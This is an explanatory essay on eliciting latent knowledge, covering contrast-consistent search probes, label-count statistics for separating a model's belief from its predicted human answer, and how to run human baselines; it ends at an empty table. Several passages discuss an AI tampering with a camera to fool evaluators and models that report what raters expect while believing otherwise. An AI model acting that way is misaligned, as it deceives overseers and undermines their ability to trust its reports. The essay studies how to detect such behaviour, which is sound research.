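# Finding verifiable questions that a model can answer but humans cannot

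## What the task is and why it arises

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding out what a model has learned about the world when the people questioning it cannot check its answers. Latent knowledge is information the model holds internally, whether or not its output includes it. The problem is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

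The difficulty comes from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, then to produce answers that people rate highly. Both stages reward agreement with human judgement, which works tolerably while the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When they can't, they rate a false answer that looks right as highly as a true one, and sometimes higher. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that the problem lies in the training objective, so larger models alone would probably not fix it. A model could represent the correct answer internally and still output the one its raters expect.

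### Two reporters that agree on every easy question

Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) and illustrated it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good, but some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, but the video doesn't show it. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, and use scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence to train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

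Two different reporters would do well in this training. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the model's internal picture of the scene into human terms. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would conclude. On scenes that people understand, both give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data give no reason to expect one over the other. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

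*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this worry. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model considers most probable. The theorem concerns training methods that look only at behaviour and have no preference among equally capable models. Even if the feedback is correct throughout training, such a method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. In the paper's example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. A model could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two would differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The theorem shows that these methods cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often they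 fail. It also does not rule out a guarantee from methods that examine the model's internals.

### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a statement is true. Truth probes are usually trained on statements that people have labelled, so they still depend on human judgement. Burns and colleagues developed a method called contrast-consistent search to build a probe without labels, and most of what follows builds on that method.

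The method of Burns and colleagues starts with yes/no questions without their answers. Each question becomes a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". For example, "Is 22+59=237?" produces one pair, and exactly one of its statements is true. The researcher runs both statements through the model and saves the activations at the last token. The two groups of activations differ because one group ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is unrelated to which statement is true. To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Ideally, the main remaining difference within a pair is that one statement is true and the other is false.

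The probe then takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the number it gives the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

- consistency loss: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss penalises that, because it is small only when one of the two numbers is near zero. For the faulty sum above, a probe with p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9 has a confidence loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a probe stuck at 0.5, and both have a consistency loss of zero. To answer a question, the researcher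 averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and takes anything above 0.5 to mean "Yes".

The answer might also come out as "No". If the two outputs are swapped, so that p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is still 0.01, but the probe now rates the faulty sum as true. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever way of assigning true and false to the groups scored better on the test set, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to choose without labels. If statements A and B come from opposite groups, exactly one is true, so the compound "both A and B" is false, and the group it lands in is the false group.

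That trick shows which end of the scale means "true", but the scale could still measure what humans believe. A person who accepts A and rejects B also rejects "both A and B", so a signal that tracks human opinion passes the same test.

The original results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a run of absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the fall may have come from the odd prompt, with no imitation of falsehood involved.)

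Later work found that the method is unreliable in its original form. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe tracking any yes/no property of the questions can achieve the optimal loss, and found probes that tracked a fictional character's opinion. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reran the method on Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was 99% or more on some datasets and 54% on another, and on several the result depended on the random starting weights. The paper traced much of the method's success to the confidence loss, which steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. Its closed-form replacement performs about as well and doesn't depend on starting weights.

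Newer label-free methods share the weakness. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels matched training on the correct ones on two standard benchmarks, but the method did no better than guessing when "better poem" secretly meant "poem that mentions the sun". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods and methods trained on easy labelled examples. None was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when the model could not answer some of the questions. They still used labels to choose the "true" direction for their label-free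 probes.

### Burns's four hypotheses

Such searches could still be used to generate candidates. Collin Burns never claimed that the 2022 experiments separated a model's belief from its prediction of human opinion. He guessed that models of that time represented roughly what a person would call true, and that a much stronger model would also represent its own view. He set out four hypotheses about that stronger model.

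1. **The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.** Whether a statement is true, and whether people would think so, both help in predicting text. Whether one particular celebrity would think so seldom does.
2. **A search can list them all.** Having found one feature with a low loss, the researcher searches for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continues until nothing new turns up.
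3. **One of them is the model's belief.** If a model reads a series of very hard questions with correct answers, it should expect the next answer to be correct too, and to predict that answer it has to represent what is correct.
4. **A few bits of information pick that one out.** Burns usually imagined one to three, and hoped to supply them without labels.

All four are predictions about systems that did not exist when he made them. The third might not hold, because a model may use its knowledge to predict text without encoding "this statement is true" in a form simple enough for a probe to find.

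A candidate feature is a signal in the activations that behaves consistently enough that it could be the model's belief about truth, but it may be something else. The predicted human answer is the candidate feature that tracks what a person would say is true. It is the human simulator's counterpart inside the model.

Burns suggested supplying the last bit by looking at questions too hard for people. On these questions, the predicted human answer should be near 0.5 and the model's belief close to 0 or 1, so one would pick the confident candidate. This is a good start, but confidence is weak evidence. People are often confidently wrong, and a correct prediction of their answer would then be confident too. A candidate that tracks some irrelevant property of the text can be just as confident. A confirmed answer shows whether the confident candidate is also right.

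A question is checkable if a computation, a formal proof, a withheld record or a later event can confirm its answer without a person having to solve it. The confirmed answer is a trusted label. A deciding question is a checkable question that the model can answer but for which the predicted human answer is wrong or undecided.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered labels of this kind. They agreed that such labels would favour the direct translator but argued that they are not enough in the worst case. A reporter could reason with the best picture of the world that people can understand, pass every labelled case, and fail once the AI exploits something outside that picture. This objection concerns training a reporter from scratch, where any function that fits the labels may emerge. Choosing from a short list requires far less from the labels, but it depends on the first two hypotheses.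 If the model's belief is not on the list, the labels will select whichever wrong candidate fits them best.

Burns himself raised a harder case, in which one candidate tracks what a misaligned AI system would say. That candidate would be confident on hard questions too. We could not use a label on an arithmetic puzzle to distinguish it from the truth unless such a system had some reason to lie about arithmetic.

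### The three conditions

A deciding question must be checkable, the model must be able to answer it, and humans must be unable to. A question that fails any of these three conditions is useless, for a different reason in each case.

Suppose a model has worked out from many small stylistic hints who wrote an anonymous medieval poem, and no surviving document names the poet. One candidate for the feature that represents the model's belief gives the attribution 0.95, and another gives it 0.5. The first may be the model's belief, or it may track some overlap in vocabulary. The question is unsuitable because nobody can check the answer to find out which. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) met this obstacle when they designed the experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They used questions that people could answer, graded from easy to hard, because there is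 normally no ground truth where human experts struggle.

A computer can instantly check whether the first bit of a sentence's SHA-256 hash is a 1 (SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits), and no person can tell by looking. But a model that only reads the question can't tell either. Its belief should be near 0.5, and any candidate that commits to an answer will match the label half the time by luck. The label gives the truth, while the researcher wants to measure the model's belief, and the two coincide only where the model knows the answer. Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that honest and truthful answers become the same once a model is capable enough and has enough information about the matter.

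How the model arrives at the answer matters too. A single-pass answer is given immediately, without written reasoning or tools. A reasoned answer follows written reasoning, search or tool use. A model that runs a hashing program will get the bit right, but the activations from its first reading of the question may contain no information about the bit. Burns and colleagues require both that the model can judge the statement and that it is actually judging it when the probe reads the activations.

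The last condition fails with "Is 22+59=237?" The model can answer this and a calculator can verify it, but the model's belief and the predicted human answer are both "No", so even a thousand such labels wouldn't help choose between them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates a closely related failure in a model trained to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same. A probe fitted only on those conversations ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Whatever its size, two labels can't be told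 apart using data in which they never differ.

Evidence for this third condition comes from a human baseline, which is the measured accuracy of a specified group of people on the same questions, with specified time and tools. This evidence is indirect because the candidate to eliminate is the model's prediction of what people would say, and the model might overestimate or underestimate people's skill.

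Three families of question come close to meeting all the conditions. The first is computation puzzles, whose answers a program can confirm but a person can't work out. The second is questions about recorded facts or later events, where the answer comes from a record that the researcher withholds or an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In a small example from Wen and colleagues, the task was to say which of two blog posts a man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers were on file. Five human annotators averaged 60% accuracy, and the model reached 80%. The third family is open research problems that AI systems have solved before people did, where a formal proof can supply the trusted label.

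## How many trusted labels are needed, and which ones count

Depending on which questions are labeled, a single label can be enough to choose between two candidates, or thousands may be too few. The number needed is determined by how often the candidates disagree on those questions, and how often the model's belief is correct when they do.

### What one label can settle

If the only two candidates left are the model's belief and the predicted human answer, a trusted label can change the odds between them only on a question where they disagree.

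Let a be the share of questions on which the belief is right, and h the share on which the predicted human answer is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent. Then the belief alone is right on a(1 − h) of the questions, and the predicted human answer alone is right on (1 − a)h. On all the others they are both right or both wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so in both cases they agree. The share of questions on which they disagree is therefore

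d = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h

and the belief wins this share of the disagreements:

w = a(1 − h) / d

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses 1 − d, the rate at which two independent observers agree by chance, to compare people's mistakes with those of image classifiers.

In the author-gender task of Wen and colleagues, the accuracies are a = 0.8 and h = 0.6. At these accuracies, the candidates disagree on 0.32 + 0.12 = 44% of questions, and the belief is correct on 0.32/0.44 = 73% of those.

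To see how many questions this takes, count the belief's lead over its rival. Each question changes the lead by +1, −1 or 0. The average change is a − h and the variance is d − (a − h)². For the better candidate to be ahead with 99% probability, the expected lead must be about 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which gives

n ≈ 5.41 × [d − (a − h)²] / (a − h)²

For the author-gender figures, this is 5.41 × 0.40/0.04, or 54 questions. An exact calculation, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives about 55. A common shortcut is to work out that about 21 disagreements are needed and divide by 0.44, which gives 47 questions. That is slightly too few, because some sets of 47 will contain fewer than 21 disagreements. With 47 questions, the right candidate wins about 98.4% of the time.

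Running the probes to get the candidates' answers requires no labels, so it makes sense to find the disagreements first and obtain labels only for those. In the same example, 23 labels are then enough. Stopping as soon as one candidate is five ahead takes about 11 labels on average, with an error rate still below 1%.

| Belief right (a) | Human answer right (h) | Disagree | Belief wins | Labels, disagreements only | Labels, random questions |
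|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 44% | 73% | 23 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | about 130 | about 265 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 50% | 51% | about 13,500 | about 27,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | never | never |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 50% | never | never |

The fifth row covers hopelessly hard questions, such as what the first bit of a hash is. The candidates disagree half the time, but each is right in half of those disagreements, so no number of labels will separate them.

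The fourth row is hardly better in practice. With a gap of one percentage point, small flaws in the question set matter more than the signal. If 52% of the correct answers are "Yes", a candidate that always outputs "Yes" scores higher than a belief that is right 51% of the time.

The number of trusted labels needed depends as much on human accuracy as on the model's. Wen and colleagues' 60% figure for human accuracy comes from 100 test questions. The same annotators were right 53.8% of the time on another 48 questions, and using that figure instead lowers the number of random questions needed from about 54 to 32.

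### Correlated errors

The independence assumption is often false. Geirhos and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2020 shared people's mistakes little more than chance would predict, but newer models can struggle with the same images that people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured the correlation, across images, between a vision model being right and the share of people who were right. It was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results are about vision, but a language model learns from human text and could easily find the same questions hard that people do.

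This kind of correlation helps. It leaves the gap a − h unchanged, and it removes equal numbers of questions that only the belief gets right and questions that only the human answer gets right from the disagreements. With a = 0.8, h = 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3, the candidates disagree on 32% of questions instead of 44%, but the belief is right in 81% of the disagreements, and the number of questions required falls from 54 to about 38. If the belief is right whenever people are, it is right in every disagreement and one label is enough. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. The researcher can count the disagreements before obtaining any labels, and a rate far from d suggests that the calculation assuming independence doesn't apply.

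### More than two candidates

Choosing among K candidates takes log₂K bits of information, so Burns's one to three bits are enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Each label would supply one bit if the belief were always right and there were always a question that split the remaining candidates in half.

Real beliefs are sometimes wrong, so each label supplies less information. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows that the most uncertainty one noisy answer can remove is the capacity of the channel. For a yes/no label that matches the belief 80% of the time, whatever the other candidates output, the capacity is 0.28 bits. Removing three bits of uncertainty would then take at least 11 labels on average, and removing ten bits would take at least 36. The way to get close to this limit is to keep splitting the remaining probability in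 half, which *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes as optimal when every answer has the same chance of being wrong.

For a guarantee, one needs an upper bound. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, faced a similar problem with image classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one classifier can learn the animal and another the background, and both will be perfect on the training data. A photograph of a cow in the desert separates them. They proved that the best of K classifiers can be selected, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

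n = 2 [ln(2K) − ln δ] / Δ²

randomly chosen labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best classifier and the second best. K appears only inside a logarithm, so each doubling of the list adds the same number of labels, about 35 when Δ = 0.2.

This bound holds however the classifiers' errors are related, and it is loose as a result. Assuming that each rival errs independently of the belief gives a tighter one. The chance that a given rival draws level or overtakes after n questions is then at most ρⁿ, where

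ρ = 1 − (√(a(1 − h)) − √((1 − a)h))²

With K − 1 rivals, the chance that any of them does so is at most (K − 1)ρⁿ. For a = 0.8 and h = 0.6, ρ is 0.952. The table shows how many random labels guarantee 99% confidence under each bound.

| Candidates (K) | Bits | Lee and colleagues' bound | Bound with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 94 |
| 8 | 3 | 369 | 133 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 612 | 235 |
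| 1,048,576 | 20 | 959 | 375 |

Going from two candidates to a million multiplies the requirement by three or four. Halving the gap between the best candidate and its closest rival has about the same effect. Anyone building a question set should therefore worry more about finding questions with a large gap than about the length of the list. (A rival that is nearly identical to the belief makes Δ tiny, but selecting it by mistake does little harm, provided it also agrees with the belief on the questions that matter later.)

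Choosing carefully which examples to label can take far fewer labels than these bounds. Lee and colleagues ranked the unlabelled examples by how much the classifiers' outputs differed and labelled only the top of the list. Sixteen labels were enough to pick the better of two classifiers in their main experiments, and a single label was enough in one experiment. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, choose each example by how much information its label should give about which model is best. In over half of 26 selection tasks, their method needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and in over 80% it needed fewer than 100.

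The method of Kay and colleagues gets part of that efficiency by first assuming that the candidates' consensus is roughly right, which would be dangerous here. If several candidates track what different groups of people believe and only one tracks what the model believes, the consensus is the human answer, so the search starts out biased against the candidate it is meant to find. Starting with equal odds for each candidate would be safer.

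### Wrong labels

If a small share e of the labels is wrong at random, more labels will make up for the errors. The candidates disagree as often as before, but the measured gap between them shrinks from a − h to (1 − 2e)(a − h), so the number of questions needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². In the author-gender example, 5% wrong labels raise the requirement from 54 questions to 68, and 10% raise it to 88.

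Errors that follow human opinion are much worse. If the candidates disagree on only 20 of 1,000 questions, and 11 of those 20 labels come from a reference work that repeats a popular mistake, the labels will select the candidate that predicts human answers, even if the other 989 labels (98.9%) are correct. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable at the training task simulates the evaluator. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the checking effort on the labels where candidates disagree.

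When the errors might fall anywhere, one can instead plan for a maximum number of them. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) studies twenty questions with a player who may give up to k false answers. For K equally likely possibilities, the best strategy needs roughly log₂K + k·log₂log₂K questions. With 1,024 possibilities, that is ten questions plus a little over three for each false answer allowed. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the questioner can split the possibilities in any way, which a researcher with a limited stock of questions usually can't.

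### How many candidates are there?

All these numbers depend on K, and people disagree enormously about K. Burns thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

Fabien Roger tested the idea in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He ran contrast-consistent search on a model's activations 20 times, each time requiring the new probe, a direction in activation space, to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. Linear combinations of good probes were often good too. Including or excluding each of the 20 directions gives 2²⁰ combinations, so Roger concluded that at least 20 bits would be needed to pick one out.

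Burns replied that he cared about directions that classify statements differently from one another. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, a great many planes can separate them. All these planes sort the statements the same way, so for his purposes they are one candidate.

Another of Roger's results is weak evidence about how many truth-like features there are. When he removed a single direction, the difference between the average true activation and the average false one, the accuracy of new probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one such feature. But a commenter on Roger's post constructed artificial data with two independent predictive directions, and the same operation made both useless.

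Measuring how often the 20 probes disagree with one another would settle this part of the dispute. Their accuracies alone don't determine this, since two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time might disagree on as few as 1% of questions or as many as 17%. An ordinary benchmark would be the wrong place to compare them, because a model's belief and its prediction of human answers classify easy questions alike, and Burns's criterion would count them as one candidate. The sensible procedure is to run all the probes on the hard, unlabelled questions, merge those that almost always agree there, and take K to be the number of groups left.

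Roger also made a more extreme argument in a comment on Burns's proposal. Suppose a model stores each fact in its own coordinate, as +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any direction made up of only +1s and −1s then gives every statement and its negation opposite values, so it looks consistent and confident. With 1,024 coordinates, the width of UnifiedQA's activations, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such directions. Burns's reply doesn't cover this case because these directions classify facts differently. The bound with independent errors would require about 14,500 labels. Worse, a label on one fact would give no information about any other.

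Roger thought this exact encoding unlikely, but suspected that real models might combine larger groups of facts in a similar way, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Another commenter objected that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can compute. Roger answered that he was counting every direction that passes the test, whether or not the model uses it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng cite classical results implying that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, if few features are active at once and the decoder may be nonlinear. So a model may have room for very many features, but they needn't be truth-like.

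Roger's own experiments are evidence against the extreme version, in which any pattern of signs is as good as any other. If that were true, an unsupervised search would pick an arbitrary pattern and be right about half the time. His probes did far better, and one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each.

Later studies of truth probes have mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in different directions and transfer poorly. But it counts a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, and Roger considered 0.4 quite high in spaces with this many dimensions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth directions for affirmative statements and for statements in general become more consistent as models become more capable, and *Testing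 the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for factual tasks grow more alike in later layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, in small models, the larger the share of facts the model doesn't know, the more a single direction misses of what a full probe can read. These results suggest counting candidates in the later layers of a capable model, on questions it can answer.

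The top candidate on a short list can still be the wrong one. The closed-form method of Schouten and Bloem returns every contrast-consistent direction in order of strength. One direction clearly stood out on a set of Amazon reviews, and two did on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. The stronger COPA direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. K is therefore about two on COPA. A few labels would pick out the second direction if some were on questions with an unpleasant correct answer and a pleasant wrong one, and others were on questions with the reverse.

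### Choosing by confidence alone

Burns's way of avoiding labels was to run both candidates on questions about which people have no view and pick the confident one, since the predicted human answer should be close to 50/50. One commenter objected that people can be confidently wrong, for example because they are being deceived. Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. That reply is fair, but the test can still fail in other ways.

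The most awkward problem comes from the confidence loss in contrast-consistent search. If the hard questions are in the training data, this loss will push the human candidate away from 0.5, the value that is supposed to identify it. The researcher should fit the probes on other questions and leave them unchanged for the test. Even that may not be enough, because Roger found that probes were often badly overconfident on new questions and sometimes rated both "Yes" and "No" as true. Their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a probe would get by outputting 0.4 every time.

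The test also fails if the model doesn't know the answers, because its belief is then near 0.5 as well.

Labels help most against a candidate that is confident but tracks something irrelevant, such as sentiment. Suppose one candidate assigns a probability of 0.95 to one answer on every question, while the other always assigns 0.5. Each label that agrees with the confident candidate multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each label that disagrees divides them by ten. Eight agreeing labels in a row multiply the odds by about 170. An irrelevant feature that is right half the time would match all eight with a probability of only 1 in 256. So we can use the confidence test to find a candidate, then confirm or reject it with fewer than ten labels on questions the model can reliably answer.

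### Questions with an expected answer

The same calculation shows why a question's difficulty is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a conjecture that mathematicians have believed for a century is finally proved. Even if no person could have found the proof, the predicted human answer was already "true". If the model's belief was also "true", the two candidates agreed, and the label can't separate them. Asking about the negation doesn't help, because both candidates switch to "false".

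An expected result may carry a little information, because expectations are usually less than certain. If the predicted human answer gives a conjecture a probability of 0.9 and the model's belief gives it 0.99, a proof multiplies the odds in favour of the belief by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. It would take 48 such theorems to move even odds to about 97 to 1. Suppose instead that the belief gives 0.99 to the conjecture being false, while the human answer gives that 0.1. A disproof then multiplies the odds by 9.9, and two such surprises move even odds to 98 to 1.

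The set needs some questions that people answer correctly as well as questions on which popular opinion is wrong. If it had only the second kind, a candidate that reverses the predicted human answer would get every question right. The first kind rules out that candidate, even though it can't separate the model's belief from the human answer. Questions with no expected answer avoid most of this difficulty, because if people are as likely to guess "Yes" as "No", a candidate that copies or contradicts them does no better than chance.

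## Showing that people cannot answer a question

The claim that humans cannot answer a question can mean at least four things: a typical person can't answer it on the spot, an expert fails after several hours with a search engine, the best specialist fails even with a computer, or nobody has answered it so far. Humans cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers only in the first and weakest sense, whereas they cannot answer an open problem in mathematics in any of the four.

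None of these is quite the condition that a deciding question has to meet, which concerns what the model predicts a person would say.

### Which person the model predicts

A language model learns from text by people of very different ability. To predict both a forum comment and a journal article, it has to predict different answers for their writers. The candidates may therefore include several predicted human answers, such as one for the general public and one for specialists. A chemistry question that the public cannot answer, but that textbooks do, can eliminate only the answer predicted for the public. Eliminating the answer predicted for specialists requires a question that specialists cannot answer either.

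A question counts as one that people cannot answer if someone who reads it and writes down an answer, as most authors do, would be wrong or have no idea. A specialist with a computer may still be able to answer it. Excluding questions that such a specialist could answer would rule out every computation puzzle, because the specialist could run the same program that confirms the answer.

No choice of questions with trusted labels can rule out one candidate, a feature that tracks what people would conclude after seeing the confirmed answer. People would normally accept that answer on a checkable question, so the feature matches the trusted labels. It differs from the truth only on questions that people could never check, or where misleading evidence would convince them. This feature is probably less useful to a model than one that tracks ordinary human opinion, since few authors have seen such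 a confirmation.

### Asking the model what people would say

The easiest way to estimate the predicted human answer is to ask the model. In a new conversation, the researcher describes a group of people (such as adults who finished secondary school, or working chemists) and the time and tools they have, then asks how many out of 100 would answer "Yes". The model should answer in a single pass, because the probe reads activations from before any written reasoning. The researcher then repeats this with the two answers in the opposite order and with the question negated, converts the results to the same scale, and averages them. An estimate near 50 suggests that people have no view. An estimate of 90 when the trusted label is "No" suggests that most people would wrongly answer "Yes".

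The share of questions that this predicted majority answers correctly is a better value for h in the calculations above than the measured accuracy of individual people.

The model's own belief may influence its estimate of what people would answer, so the researcher should ask for each in a separate conversation. A stated estimate may also differ from the feature inside the model. But these estimates need no labels, so the researcher can collect hundreds and compare them with the values of each candidate feature. The candidate whose values match the estimates most closely probably represents the predicted human answer. If two candidates match equally well, the questions may be too easy, or the model's belief may have influenced its estimates.

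A human baseline shows whether the model's estimates of how people answer are realistic. If the model estimates that 50% of people will answer "Yes" to a question and 85% do, the model's figure is closer to what we want to eliminate, but relying on a model that misjudges people so badly is risky. The safest questions are those where both the estimate and the baseline show that people are undecided or wrong.

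### Running a human baseline

Most published human scores lack the detail needed to reuse them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a score but not the number of people, and only one stated a time limit. The paper also tested 153 people on 960 such questions. They were right 67% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the lower score and only 6 beat the higher one.

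In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that a report on tests of chemical and biological knowledge give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the time allowed and spent, the tools, the incentives, the uncertainty in the score, and any difference between the human test and the model's. They draw on guidance about human baselines that Wei and colleagues published the same year. They also warn that poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline. This error is especially tempting for someone looking for questions that a model can answer but humans cannot, because it makes every question look harder for humans than it is.

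**People.** The choice of participants depends on whom the baseline is meant to represent. For the public, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It adds that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability. For specialists, *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, is a good example. Its 24 researchers all had experience related to their tasks, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt makes sense for a claim that specialists can't do something, but estimating what a typical specialist would say requires the whole spread of answers.

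A time limit can make people fail questions they could otherwise answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They answered 49% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with a published figure of 93.5% for people without that limit. Running a pilot with a few people outside the sample shows how long the questions take.

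Participants need the tools that the claim allows, which usually include a search engine but not an AI system. If participants secretly use a chatbot, their accuracy partly reflects the chatbot's ability. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had little confidence. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Without the tools they need, people score lower than they otherwise would. The published human accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 99%, but participants in the study by Kang and colleagues reached only 61%, perhaps because they couldn't enlarge the image.

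Paying people a fixed fee plus a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to try. One experiment in the review *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) paid £0.50 for each correct answer. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of paying specialists $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

**Format.** People should answer exactly the same questions as the probe. When Kang and colleagues replaced two-option questions with the original versions, most of which had more options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Participants should also state how confident they are, since an answer alone doesn't show whether someone was guessing.

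### How many people and how many questions

Suppose people get 60 out of 100 yes/no questions right, with one answer per question. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. This barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing, and the exact binomial interval, 49.7% to 69.7%, includes it. If the model's belief is right 80% of the time, the number of random labels needed is about 25 if people's true accuracy is 50.4% and about 190 if it is 69.6%.

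Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 370 answers. McCaslin and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which gives the number of answers needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. This calculation gives about 194 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the 100 answers come from five people answering the same 20 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the interval widens to between 46% and 74%.

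Judging individual questions takes more people. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 two-choice questions, everyone guesses, and the researcher keeps the questions that every participant gets wrong. With three participants per question, about 125 questions will pass by chance and look like shared human mistakes. With ten, about one will. In either case, the researcher should test the final set again with new people, because the original answers were used to select it.

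Average accuracy also doesn't show how often the majority is right. If 60% of people answer each two-option question correctly, a majority vote of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. If people instead know the answers to a fifth of the questions and guess the rest, the majority will be right on only 60%. Individual accuracy is 60% in both cases, but a candidate that tracks the most common answer would be almost perfect on the first set of questions, which would make it very hard to separate from the truth. Baselines should include both individual and majority accuracy, as Xu and colleagues did with more than 420 online participants.

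| Questions | Individual people | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
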